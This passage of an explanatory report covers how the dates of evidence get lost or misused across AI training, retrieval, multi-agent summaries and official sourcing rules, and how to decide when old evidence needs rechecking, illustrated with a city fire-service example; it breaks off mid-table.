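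*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), by Gao and colleagues, describes a method that puts the web address in front of each document and leaves it out near the end of training, so that the finished model also works without addresses. The method made training up to 33% faster with almost no overhead, which gives developers a commercial reason to use source information during training. However, it does not let the model name its source afterwards, and a web address gives little information about a page's age.

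A stricter approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Such a model cannot leak later facts if the texts are dated correctly. A page published in 2014 and edited in 2020 could introduce later facts if it is dated 2014. Qian and colleagues tested three families of these models, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after each cutoff, about the same as guessing. The models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and may be too small to memorize stock prices. So far, they avoid hindsight partly because they retain few facts, and each new cutoff requires training another model.

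*TiMoE* (2025) combines several smaller models, called experts, trained on different periods, and switches off those from after the date of the question. This removes the later weights from the calculation, which an instruction to ignore later events does not do. The best versions scored about 3% higher on questions about time than ordinary models of similar size that received the date in the prompt. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) notes the drawback that models trained separately for different periods have to be aligned afterwards.

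| Method | What it makes possible | Result so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date before each text | Questions about a chosen year | Better memory of changing facts | A correct date for every text |
| Document identifier | Citing a training document | Faithful citations on synthetic data | A second round of training and altered copies |
| Web address before each text | Steering the model by type of source | Up to 33% faster training | Almost none |
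| Text up to a date only | Tests without hindsight | Near-chance accuracy in small models | A new model for every date |
| One expert per period | Switching off later knowledge | About 3% better on questions about time | Several experts, and a date for every question |

The city does not need any of this for its own small model. The city can use the point-in-time join to build a training table for any past date, then retrain the model in minutes.

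### Tracing an output to training examples

Suppose the city's model says that a warehouse is empty. Which past cases led it to say so, and how old are they?

The clearest definition of a training example's influence is how the model's answer would change without it. If the city removes one case from the training table, retrains the model and gets a different answer, that case influenced the original answer. Testing every case this way takes about three and a half days for a model with 5,000 cases that trains in a minute, and is infeasible for a large language model.

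*Influence functions* estimate the effect without retraining. Training tries to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. If *n* is the number of training examples, removing example *z* changes the loss on a test case *t* by roughly:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g(t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

The gradients g(t) and g(z) show how each case would push the weights. If both push in the same direction, removing *z* makes the prediction for *t* worse. *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse converts a push into a change in the weights.

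The estimate is very accurate for a very simple model. Suppose a model predicts 0.20, the average of 100 outcomes, 20 of which were "occupied". The estimated effect of removing one occupied case is to lower the prediction by 0.8/100, or 0.0080. The true effect is 0.8/99, or 0.0081. But the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss has a simple shape near that point. Large networks satisfy neither condition well. *H* is also far too large to calculate for them, so researchers approximate it.

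Duplicates cause a further problem, even with exact retraining. If a report appears twice in the training data, removing either copy alone may change almost nothing, so both seem unimportant. Measuring the report's effect requires removing both copies at once.

This suggests a more practical test for the city, which is to leave out all cases from one year at a time and retrain. Covering 2009 to 2026 takes only 18 runs. If the answer for the warehouse changes when the cases from 2009 to 2015 are missing, it rests on old evidence. The city should also train a few times on the full table with different random starting weights, because some answers change from run to run even when no cases are removed.

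OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that appear word for word in a model's answer. It shows the documents containing those passages within seconds, although the data contains trillions of tokens. This is possible only because the institute publishes its training data.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from many other pages, or put together a common phrase without any of them. The search also misses the page the model learned the fact from if that page uses different words, as it may. To establish cause, someone would have to train the model without the document.

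Matches are still useful for checking dates. If an answer about fire rules matches only pages from before 2022, a user has good reason to look up the current rules. The relevant date is when someone wrote the passage, not when the page appeared.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is data that a program generates, often to add training examples where real ones are scarce. Suppose the city has few reports on converted warehouses, so on 1 September 2026 it asks gpt-oss-120b to write 1,000 more. Every report has that generation date, but in the test by Pęzik and colleagues, the model's knowledge of news ended in September 2023, so whatever the reports imply about the world is probably at least three years old. If another developer collects the reports from the web in 2027, they will look like recent evidence.

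To correct the date, the developer would need to know which model wrote each text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested how well a classifier could identify this afterwards, using texts about financial risk written by seven language models. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Treatment of the text | Correct model named |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
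| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to hide its origin | 46.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

Letting the software abstain when its confidence was low helped with paraphrases, but not with texts in the style of company filings. A version with this option still gave a single wrong answer for 41% of those texts. Training the software on examples of each kind of rewriting raised accuracy above 99%, but a developer who collects text from the web does not know what kinds of rewriting to expect.

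The software distinguished generated texts from human ones almost perfectly throughout. It would probably be less reliable on other material. The human texts were extracts from company filings and the generated ones were summaries, so the software may partly have learned to tell extracts from summaries.

Armstrong also tested whether source information helps to choose good training data. In each of three rounds, a model generated 160 texts, and half of them went into its next round of training. One rule kept the texts that the software could least confidently assign to a known source. Another kept those that a separate model predicted best. The model got worse at predicting human text at nearly the same rate under both rules. With five runs for each rule, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, so it does not show that the rules are equally good. It also does not support the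 idea that knowing a text's source is enough to judge its value for training.

The city can avoid the guesswork by recording the model, its version and the prompt whenever the city generates a text. The model's measured cutoff then gives a rough limit on how recent the evidence can be, unless the prompt contained newer facts. If the prompt contained the inspector's report, the text's claims about the building have an evidence date of 15 January 2024, regardless of when the model wrote them. Ten variants generated from that report are still evidence from a single visit.

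## Stating the date of the evidence in a model's output

On 1 October 2026 the fire crew asks about the building, and the tablet shows "occupied, 92%". The city kept the dates of its records through storage, fusion and feature building, but this output includes none of them. The crew cannot tell whether the 92% is based on last month's meter reading or on an inspector's visit 990 days ago.

### A dated answer

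One answer often contains several claims, and their evidence can differ in age by years. The city therefore describes each claim separately, with its sources, their observation times and the oldest date on which the claim depends. Where a date has been lost, the record contains the word "unknown". Suppose the crew also needs the number of exits, which the service takes from an undated floor plan that the city loaded on 8 May 2019. The full record looks like this:

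```json
{
  "building": 17,
  "decision_date": "2026-10-01",
  "sources": {
    "image": {"from": "aerial survey company",
              "observed": "2021-06-10", "loaded": "2023-03-04"},
    "visit": {"from": "city inspector",
              "observed": "2024-01-15", "loaded": "2024-01-20"},
    "meter": {"from": "electricity company",
              "observed": "2026-09-01", "loaded": "2026-09-02"},
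    "plan":  {"from": "housing department",
              "observed": "unknown", "loaded": "2019-05-08"}
  },
  "claims": [
    {"claim": "occupied", "value": "yes", "confidence": 0.92,
     "rests_on": "(image and visit) or meter",
     "oldest_date": "2026-09-01"},
    {"claim": "residents", "value": 20, "typical_error": 8.5,
     "rests_on": "visit and meter",
     "oldest_date": "2024-01-15"},
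    {"claim": "exits", "value": 2,
     "rests_on": "plan",
     "oldest_date": "unknown", "not_after": "2019-05-08"}
  ]
}
```

A program fills in `oldest_date` by applying the date rule for combined results to the formula in `rests_on`. The rule takes the older date for records used jointly and the newer date for alternative routes.

A plan with an unknown date must have been drawn no later than the day it was loaded. This one was loaded on 8 May 2019, so it is at least 2,703 days old. If a claim needed both the plan and the inspection, the date of its oldest evidence would be unknown but no later than 8 May 2019. If either were enough, the claim's date would be 15 January 2024, when the inspection took place. An empty date field is riskier than one marked "unknown", because the next program may fill it with the load time or the current date.

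The record stores dates and not ages, since an age is wrong by the next morning. The tablet can calculate the ages when the crew asks:

- Occupied: yes (meter, 30 days old)
- People: 40 counted 990 days ago, about 10 estimated from the meter 30 days ago
- Exits: 2 (plan of unknown date, more than 7 years old)

This display leaves out the combined estimate of 20, because the building may well hold either 10 people or 40. It takes three lines instead of one, which matters in a moving vehicle. ("Deciding when evidence is too old" covers how people respond to such dates.)

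### Why 92% does not contain the age

Different evidence can produce the same score. A fresh meter reading that correctly indicates occupancy 92 times out of 100 gives 92%. So does a 990-day-old inspection that was certain on the day of the visit, if the chance that its finding still holds declines by 0.0084% a day, because exp(−0.000084 × 990) ≈ 0.92. To be more certain, a crew needs a second kind of evidence in the first case and a new visit in the second.

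The score may not fall as the evidence ages. If the engineer did not give the model the age of its inputs, the same three records will produce a score of 92% in both 2026 and 2036.

A well-calibrated score allows for old evidence only on average, because it matches how often the model was right across all past cases. Suppose two thirds of those cases had fresh evidence and the model was right in 98% of them, while it was right in 80% of the rest. Its overall rate is 92%, which is too low for the cases with fresh evidence and too high for the others. A model that receives the age of the evidence can learn to separate the two groups, but nobody can work out the date from its score. If landlords start converting warehouses faster than they did in the training years, someone who sees the date can allow for that.

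### Where a retrieval system loses dates

The city could also let crews type questions to a language model. A model's training data ends at its cutoff, so many services use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which searches a collection of documents when a question arrives. A program splits the documents into passages and indexes them in advance. For each question, it finds the passages that match best, often ranks them again with a slower and more careful method, and gives the model the top few with the question. The model writes an answer and may cite the passages.

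Dates can disappear at four of these steps.

The inspector's report has the date of the visit at the top and the head count of 40 people on page 3. When the program splits the report into passages, the passage with the head count has no date unless the program copies the date into every passage. Passages are often short. The experiments with Wikipedia pages in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) used passages of 1,000 characters, which is less than a typical page.

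**Indexing.** An index holds the text and whatever other fields an engineer chose to include. The easiest date to include is the one the collecting software adds automatically. Oh and colleagues give two examples, both load times, from services that fetch web pages: Diffbot's "crawlTimestamp" field and Firecrawl's "previousScrapeAt" field.

Some systems summarise passages to save space before the model reads them. This can easily turn "On 15 January I counted 40 people" into "the building has 40 residents", which omits the date and uses the present tense, so a past observation reads as if it were still true.

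A link in a model's output shows where a claim came from but not when someone made the observation behind it. It also opens the current page, which may differ from the text the model received. A citation should therefore include the observation time and point to a stored copy of that text.

Even when a date survives, it may be the wrong one. Suppose the city puts the inspector's findings on a web page:

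| Event | Date | Apparent age on 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | 15 January 2024 | 990 days |
| City publishes the page | 1 March 2024 | 944 days |
| Clerk corrects a typo | 12 May 2026 | 142 days |
| Search program copies the page | 30 September 2026 | 1 day |

Only the first row gives the age of the evidence. The update date is especially tempting to use instead, because it suggests that someone has reviewed the page. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found most updates to web pages are minor but still reset the date on the page. Search engines often rank pages higher when they look fresh, so website owners have a reason to make such changes.

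### Ranking by relevance and date

Ordinary retrieval does not filter out old text. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for the effect of outdated information, reports that systems that ignored time retrieved outdated passages slightly more often than current ones. Systems that took time into account still retrieved outdated passages for more than half of the questions. These passages also harmed the answers far more than off-topic passages did, which makes sense because an old head count looks like an answer to the question.

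Time-aware retrieval adds the date to the ranking. In a simple version, a document loses half of its freshness every year:

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × 2^(−age in days / 365)

Suppose the collection contains the inspector's report and a newsletter of 1 September 2026 that mentions the street in passing:

| Document | Relevance | Date used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's report | 0.9 | Visit, 990 days ago | 0.53 |
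| Newsletter | 0.6 | Publication, 30 days ago | 0.77 |
| Inspector's report | 0.9 | Crawl, 1 day ago | 0.95 |

With the correct date, the newsletter outranks the report, even though only the report is based on a count of the residents. Using the crawl date puts the report first, but for the wrong reason, since it would do the same if the report were twenty years old. The half-life of one year is also arbitrary, and no single value would suit both head counts and roof shapes.

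*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested a ranking method on sets of one current and two outdated documents. The method combined relevance, recency and signs that a newer document had replaced an older one. When two models had answered correctly without documents, retrieval sometimes made their answers wrong. The ranking method lowered the rate at which this happened by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it rank outdated documents first.

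If the collection contains several versions of the same page, a program can instead choose the latest version from before the date in question, much as a point-in-time join does. In tests by Oh and colleagues, this made models 15 to 31 points more accurate on questions about an earlier date than showing them both versions did. The program has to be able to identify the two texts as versions of one page, and it discards any later correction.

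### Do models prefer newer text?

Fang and colleagues asked seven language models to rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query, then put a false publication date in front of each passage and asked again. They dated the first-ranked passage 1926, the second 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years later, and one passage moved 95 places.

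The shift is smaller than it sounds, since the top ten would have become 90 years newer if the models had ranked by date alone. The design also exaggerates the shift somewhat, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates and any reshuffling makes it newer. A model that ranks the same list twice may reshuffle it a little even without dates.

They also compared pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. When they dated the passage a model preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025, models reversed up to a quarter of their choices on average. The larger models were less affected, and all seven date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers call this a bias, which it is for a question about the chemistry of salt. But someone asking who lives in a building should prefer the newer of two equally relevant texts, provided the dates are real.

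### Can models tell when a document has expired?

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed in medicine, law, software or online platform policy. They selected the questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then gave it one outdated document. A small Llama model no longer answered 30% of its medical questions correctly, and a small Qwen model 37%. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. Designers of retrieval systems often include such an instruction to stop models from inventing things. In a stress test, GPT-5.5, a newer and much stronger model, no longer gave the correct answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly.

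A misleading label can increase the harm done by an outdated document. When the heading described the document as the "most current", the share of spoiled answers rose from 36% to 60% for Qwen, though only from 30% to 34% for Llama. An index that marks its latest copy of a page as "current" could have the same effect.

The most useful of their experiments kept the document fixed and changed only the date of the question. In 50 cases, the old guidance was still valid on one date and no longer valid on the other, so a model should have changed its answer. The researchers gave the models either the dates alone or the dates and a statement of when the guidance stopped applying:

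| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

A document from 2015 contains no hint that the guidance changed in 2019, so a model that sees only the date has to know about the change already. The first column therefore doesn't show that these models cannot handle dates. The statement in the other columns almost gives the model the answer. Still, the result shows that a pipeline should pass on the end of the valid time when it is known. For the old warehouse entry, the city knows that this was 1 May 2022 and should include it with the passage. It cannot do the same for the dwelling, because nobody knows when the last resident will leave or whether they already have. The last-confirmed date is the best available substitute there, but the experiment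 suggests that weaker models may not make much use of it.

### What happens when the dates conflict

Oh and colleagues tested a conflict that easily arises in practice, when an old version of a page is collected after a newer one. In their example, a Wikipedia page from August 2024 gives an ice hockey player's team as the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the version from July 2025 gives the Boston Bruins. The model is given both texts, each with its correct version date and a collection date, and is asked which team he played for on 16 July 2025. One of the collection dates is also 16 July 2025.

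The collection date should make no difference. But when the researchers moved the date in the question from the newer text to the older one, many models switched to the old team. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost:

| Model and condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, 595 pages | 38 to 51 |
| The same five, told to ignore collection dates, 128 pages | 38 to 51 |
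| Qwen3.5-35B without reasoning first | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with reasoning first | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano with reasoning first | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.4 to 2.3 |

Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, fell from 77% to 28%. The five open-weight models lost even more on records of invented companies and people, so memorization of the real answers does not explain the effect. The two strongest models' scores barely changed on the Wikipedia pages. Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points on the invented records at its low-effort setting, but mostly because it gave longer answers that included the correct one.

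The large losses occurred only when a collection date matched or was close to the date in the question. When both pages had been collected months later, a swap caused a loss of at most about 6 points. The fire crew could still face the large losses, because they ask about today and their search program may have copied its pages last night.

The city should therefore keep the crawl date in its logs for audits but, at least with smaller models, leave it out of the model's input. Adding the real collection date, which was the same for both versions, still lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 points compared with leaving the field out, and the loss was statistically clear in three of the five models. Part of the loss came from the extra field and its explanation, not from the date itself.

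### Agents that pass on summaries

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as search engines or databases along the way. Large tasks often involve several agents that read each other's output. Suppose one agent looks up the inspector's report, a second summarises the whole street, and a third writes a briefing for the crew:

| Hand-over | What the next step receives | What is lost |
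|---|---|---|
| Database to first agent | "40 residents, inspection" | The visit date, if the query did not ask for it |
| First agent to second | "Building 17 has 40 residents" | The source |
| Second agent to third | "About 55 people live on the street" | Which buildings, and which counts are old |
| Third agent to crew | "Expect around 55 people" | Any sign that the number is a sum |

Each sentence follows reasonably from the one before. The last one also comes with a new date, that of the briefing.

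*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to record such chains. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent and each use of a tool as an activity. If the tool calls a language model, the software also saves the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. Programmers add one line of code above each tool and wrap the model in another piece of software, and this information is recorded while the agents work.

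One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next layer, and a program scores the options. An agent then prompts GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice influences the next, so an early mistake can spread through thousands of layers. With a saved graph of these steps, an engineer can start from a strange decision and follow the links back through the prompt and the scores to the sensor data, or forward to the layers the decision affected.

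The preliminary evaluation shows that the graph can answer five kinds of question on a workflow that imitates the planned one, whose live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development. It does not measure how often engineers find the cause of an error or how much the recording slows the agents down.

The printer is also an easy case for dates because the sensors measure while the agents are working, so the time of the run is almost the observation time. In the city, the same log would show that an agent read the inspector's report on 1 October 2026, but the graph would contain the visit date only if the report's text or a separate field included it. The links are also too coarse to trace single claims. If a prompt contains ten reports, the graph connects the response to the whole prompt, and nobody can tell which report a particular sentence came from.

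It is better for the agents to pass on identifiers and for ordinary software to handle the dates. The second agent then writes "about 55 people live on the street" with the identifiers of the three counts it added. A program looks up their observation times, applies the date rule and attaches the result. If an agent makes a claim without an identifier, the program enters "unknown". No model has to copy a date correctly, which helps in a long chain. If each step is right 90% of the time, only 59% of claims get through five steps without an error. An agent can still attach the wrong identifier, so somebody has to check samples against the sources.

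### What intelligence agencies have to state

The closest thing to a rule on evidence age comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, took effect on 22 January 2015, according to an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts must add a numbered endnote for every source on which a judgement depends, and they should cite the most original suitable source. Each endnote must include who produced the source, an identifier that leads to the source and its publication date.

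The directive also calls for a short description of the source when the time of the information is "significantly different from the time of publication". This description may cover the "age and continued currency of information". An analyst who cites a 2023 map made from the 2021 photograph would therefore have to mention the two-year gap if two years counts as "significantly different", a phrase the directive does not define.

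The directive has two further gaps. If a web page's publication date is unknown, the endnote gives the date the analyst opened the page, which is equivalent to a load time. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency may send out a report without full sourcing and has up to 30 days to reissue it with full sourcing, which would have been too late for the school in Minab. The directive also applies only to the types of product that agencies designate, and whether these include target records does not appear to be public.

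Federal News Network reported that a newer standard under the same directive, ICS 206-01, dates from 2 December 2024 and covers public and commercial data, including services that use AI. According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts must now cite an AI tool like any other source, with enough detail for a reader to judge its output. When a company resells data, the citation should include who created the data and how the company changed it. If a source that shaped the conclusions changes quickly, the agency must keep a copy for at least a year. These rules should prevent analysts from citing "an AI summary" in place of the reports behind it, but readers still depend on the analyst's description to know how old those reports are.

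### Proposals for health records and published claims

*AI Transparency on FHIR* is a draft guide for marking data that AI produced or changed. It comes from HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health records. The version HL7 put to a ballot is labelled as having no official release yet, and a working version continues to change.

The guide defines a short tag, AIAST, that marks a whole record or a single field as the work of AI. A separate provenance record lists the model, the people who checked the result, the prompt and the patient data the model received. Its "occurred" field holds the time of the activity.

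In one of HL7's examples, a doctor receives a PDF of a patient's blood test, and an AI system turns it into structured records. "Occurred" is then the day the system read the PDF, though the laboratory may have tested the blood months earlier. FHIR has a field for the time of the test, but the system has to find that date in the PDF and copy it. The ballot text includes "data quality" among the things to document and explains it as completeness, accuracy, consistency and reliability, without listing the age of the data.

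Forethought, a research organisation, published a more ambitious idea in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *AI Content Provenance Tracing* describes it as software that would break documents into individual claims and trace each one through its citations to the original data. A reader could then open the whole chain behind any sentence. This would have exposed the housing department's copied head count, because the software would look for claims that only seem to have several sources. Its measure of "temporal degradation" refers to the accuracy a claim loses as people repeat it, not to the age of the evidence. Longterm Wiki describes the idea as mostly conceptual and estimates that tracing one claim would cost $10 to $100. A city could afford that for a few disputed buildings but hardly for every call.

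Libraries and publishers are at an earlier stage. In *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026), the director of NISO, an American standards body, announced pilot projects on source information in AI systems. The projects will focus on retrieval because a base model cannot attribute a specific fact to a specific text.

| Scheme | Status | Date it records | Evidence age |
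|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 206 | In force since 2015 | Publication, or online access | In a description, if the gap is significant |
| ICS 206-01 | In force since 2024 | Follows ICD 206 | Follows ICD 206 |
| HL7 AI Transparency | Draft | Time of the AI activity | Only through the linked input data |
| PROV-AGENT | Working software, preliminary test | Time of each step | Only if the input data includes it |
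| Forethought's sketch | Concept | None specified | Not included |
| NISO | Pilots announced | Undecided | Undecided |

None of these schemes requires a model's output to give the age of the evidence for each claim. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that designers build retrieval systems to store periods of validity and links from old documents to their replacements.

Without waiting for a standard, the city can require in its contract that every claim come with the observation time of the oldest record it depends on, or with the word "unknown". A supplier could meet this requirement by writing "unknown" everywhere, so the contract should also limit how often the word may appear in the fields that matter most to a crew.

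## Deciding when evidence is too old

The aerial image of 10 June 2021 is also the city's only record of a warehouse next door to the crew's building. An official planning inspections on 1 October 2026 can see that this evidence is 1,939 days old, but still has to decide whether to trust the label or send an inspector.

### A threshold for rechecking

Suppose warehouses change use at a constant rate of *r* per year and the image is *a* years old. Divide that time into *n* short periods. The chance of a change in each period is about ra/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − ra/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−ra), which has the same form as the validity formula in the first section. Therefore:

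chance of a change = 1 − exp(−ra)

*A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) uses the same expression for web pages that a search engine copied some time ago.

If the official trusts the label, the expected cost is the chance of a change times the cost of acting on a wrong label. In the simplest case, a recheck has a fixed cost and always reveals the truth. The official should then recheck when:

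chance of a change × cost of an error > cost of a recheck

Say that *r* is 4% a year, a wrong label wastes six hours of the fire service's planning, and a recheck takes one hour. The threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%.

| Date used for the image | Age | Chance of a change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation time | 5.31 years | 19.1% | Recheck |
| Load time | 3.58 years | 13.3% | Keep the label |

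Using the wrong date reverses the decision. Solving the formula for the age gives a limit of 1,665 days, which the image reached on 31 December 2025. An official who counts from the load time would trust the image until 24 September 2027.

Wrongly keeping the label on a single building wastes about nine minutes on average, because keeping it is expected to lose 1.15 hours and a recheck takes 1 hour. If the same image shows 5,000 warehouses, the mistake wastes about 740 hours. The date changes the decision only for rates between 3.4% and 5.1% a year. Below that range neither age justifies a recheck, and above it both do.

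The model is less useful during a fire. If overlooking a resident is 10,000 times as bad as checking, the threshold is 0.01%, and the image passed it within a day of the flight. A crew should search the building whenever it safely can, however recent the record is.

### Estimating the rate of change

Search engines have long needed estimates of how often pages change to decide how often to revisit them. In *How dynamic is the web?*, Brewington and Cybenko (2000) used data on page changes to estimate how fast a search engine had to re-index a web of about 800 million pages.

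The city can use old inspections. If inspectors visited 200 warehouses twice, five years apart, and found that 36 had changed use, the obvious estimate is 36 changes in 1,000 building-years, or 3.6% a year. This is slightly too low, because a building that changed after two years was a warehouse for only two of the five. Solving the formula for *r* corrects this:

r = −ln(1 − 36/200) / 5 ≈ 4.0% a year

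Counting the checks that reveal a change underestimates how often a page changes, because several changes between two checks look like one. The error grows when changes are frequent compared with checks. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) simulates a page that changes five times per unit of time on average and a program that checks it three times, both at random moments. Counting this way would find about 1.9 changes per unit of time on average.

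Even with 200 warehouses, the rate is uncertain. Its 95% range is about 2.7% to 5.3% a year, and at the lower end the image would not yet need a recheck.

The model also makes assumptions that the city should test:

- **The rate is constant.** *Timely crawling of high-quality ephemeral new content* (2013) notes that earlier research had found daily and weekly trends in how often web pages change. Warehouse conversions can come in waves too.
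- **All buildings have the same rate.** If half the warehouses change at 8% a year and the rest never do, the chance for the first half is 34.6% and for the second half zero. A single rate of 4% sends inspectors to both.
- **Buildings do not change back.** If former warehouses return to their old use at the same rate of 4%, the chance that the label is wrong today is 17.3%, barely above the threshold.
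- **A recheck always finds the change.** If it finds only 80% of changes, the threshold rises to 20.8% and the image no longer justifies the visit. The city may do better with a more thorough check.

Information that arrives after the last check can also change the estimated chance of a change. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm* treats each unreliable signal of a possible change as extra time since the last check. If the city counted a planning application as ten extra years, an application for the warehouse next door would raise the chance of a change from 19% to 46%.

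### Expiry rules in use

Many organisations set a fixed age limit instead of estimating a rate. Garmin's *Weather Product Age*, for example, describes a cockpit display that shows the age of each weather product in white until half its limit has passed, and then in amber. At the limit, the display removes the product and shows dashes in place of the age. Radar images expire after 30 minutes and airport weather reports after 90.

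These ages are counted from when the weather service compiles the product, but a radar image combines scans that several stations made earlier. Counting from compilation is the same mistake as counting from the load time, as the official does. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, warned that the real conditions can be as much as 20 minutes older than the displayed age, according to AVweb's *NTSB Warns Pilots*. An image could therefore be nearly 35 minutes old while its age is still in white. In one crash, an aircraft broke up in a developing rain shower, killing the pilot and four passengers. AOPA, an American pilots' association, reports that the last three radar images should have displayed an age of one minute, although the conditions they showed were six to almost eight minutes old.

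A second aviation rule allows old data to be used with a warning. Pilots need the local air pressure to set their altimeters. FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), a manual from the American aviation regulator, tells controllers to pass on an old setting to aircraft en route but to add the words "more than one hour old". The current text, FAA's *Section 7. Altimeter Settings*, also accounts for how fast the pressure is changing. If the weather report includes "pressure falling rapidly", controllers must give aircraft on certain approaches new settings as often as practical.

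A fixed age limit can stay in force after the reason for it no longer applies, as happened with blood tests before transfusions. American rules once required a patient's sample to be less than 48 hours old. Fish (1994) explains in *Recipient Serum Samples*, a memo from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the agency chose this limit in the 1970s because experts thought older samples might lack complement. This group of blood proteins helped the test detect dangerous antibodies. In 1984 the FDA allowed other methods for part of the test. By 1994 the rule was still in force, but the FDA no longer considered the limit a serious concern and expected blood banks to set their own.

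According to FindLaw, the newer rule requires a blood sample less than 3 days old if the patient has been pregnant or received a transfusion in the previous 3 months. Either event can cause the body to form new antibodies, so the limit applies to the patients whose blood is most likely to have changed.

Credit reports have much longer limits. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* generally bars agencies from reporting bankruptcies after ten years and most other negative items after seven, but sets no limit for criminal convictions. For a debt that a lender hands to a collector, the seven years begin 180 days after the borrower fell behind, so passing the debt to another collector doesn't restart the period.

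These limits do not apply to loans or life insurance of at least $150,000, or to jobs that pay at least $75,000 a year. The law therefore allows older evidence when more is at stake, while the recheck rule requires newer evidence. The difference makes sense because a record of a missed payment in 2015 stays accurate as it ages. The limits seem to serve fairness to the borrower more than accuracy, and the law gives fairness less weight in large transactions.

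| Evidence | Limit | Counted from | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit radar image | 30 minutes | Compilation of the image | Remove it |
| Altimeter setting, 2014 manual | 1 hour | Not specified | Warn the pilot |
| Blood sample, higher-risk patients | 3 days | Not specified | Use a fresh sample |
| Debt in collection | 7 years | 180 days after the borrower fell behind | Leave it out, except in large transactions |

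Fixed limits are easy to program and audit, and nobody has to guess a rate. But a single limit is too long for some cases and too short for others. With the costs above, a warehouse in a street where 15% of buildings change use each year needs a recheck after 444 days, while a church with a rate of 0.2% can wait 91 years. The second figure relies far too heavily on an uncertain rate. A sensible compromise is to set a risk-based limit for each group of buildings and a fixed maximum, perhaps ten years, for all of them. Someone independent should set the rates and costs, because a department that is short of inspectors can eliminate its backlog on paper by assuming a lower rate.

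### What to do with old evidence

A recheck is only one possible response.

Fetching new data is best when it is quick and the new data could reveal the change. The service can request yesterday's meter reading within seconds, but a new aerial image may not show a change of use.

**Lowering the confidence** suits programs that compare probabilities, much as weighting by age suits head counts. If the label was 95% reliable when the camera took the image, it is now about 77% reliable. A program that only checks whether the figure is above 50% will treat both values the same.

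Warning the user that data is old works if the user has time to act on the warning and knows how. A pilot who hears that the altimeter's pressure setting is old can allow more height above the ground.

Sending the case to a person helps only if that person can get evidence the system lacks. Otherwise, the review just delays the decision and adds a signature, as the repeated reviews of the Minab school's record apparently did.

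A system should refuse to answer from old evidence when a wrong action would be much worse than a delay. An attack on a building can usually wait for a recent picture because the target won't move. Refusing is a poor choice for a fire crew, which cannot wait and might take a blank screen to mean that nobody is inside.

### Whether people use a displayed age

Yuchnovicz, Novacek and colleagues (2001), in *Use of a Data-Linked Weather Information Display*, tested 24 instrument-qualified pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots flew through an area of storms with almost no view outside. Half had a cockpit display with radar images. The researchers told these pilots twice that the images could be 7 to 14 minutes old and that they should compare the time on the image with the cockpit clock.

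Many of the pilots soon treated the images as current. Two explained that images 7 to 14 minutes old were real time to them, compared with a preflight chart that could be hours old. Others assumed the same age for every image, because working out each age while flying would have been too much effort. Some relied so heavily on the display that they did not ask for weather information from other sources. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and neglect other evidence.

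The experiment does not show that old images led to worse decisions. On the first leg, which tested the effect of the delay, the display made no statistically significant difference. On the second leg, more pilots with the display than without it made a poor decision, but that leg tested whether they could judge their distance from the storms. With 12 pilots in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. They had no equipment to track eye movements, so they relied on interviews to learn how pilots used the image times.

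The format of the date makes a large difference. Hua (2014), in *Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment*, showed 21 students pairs of radar images and asked which image in each pair was more recent, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Format | Correct | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
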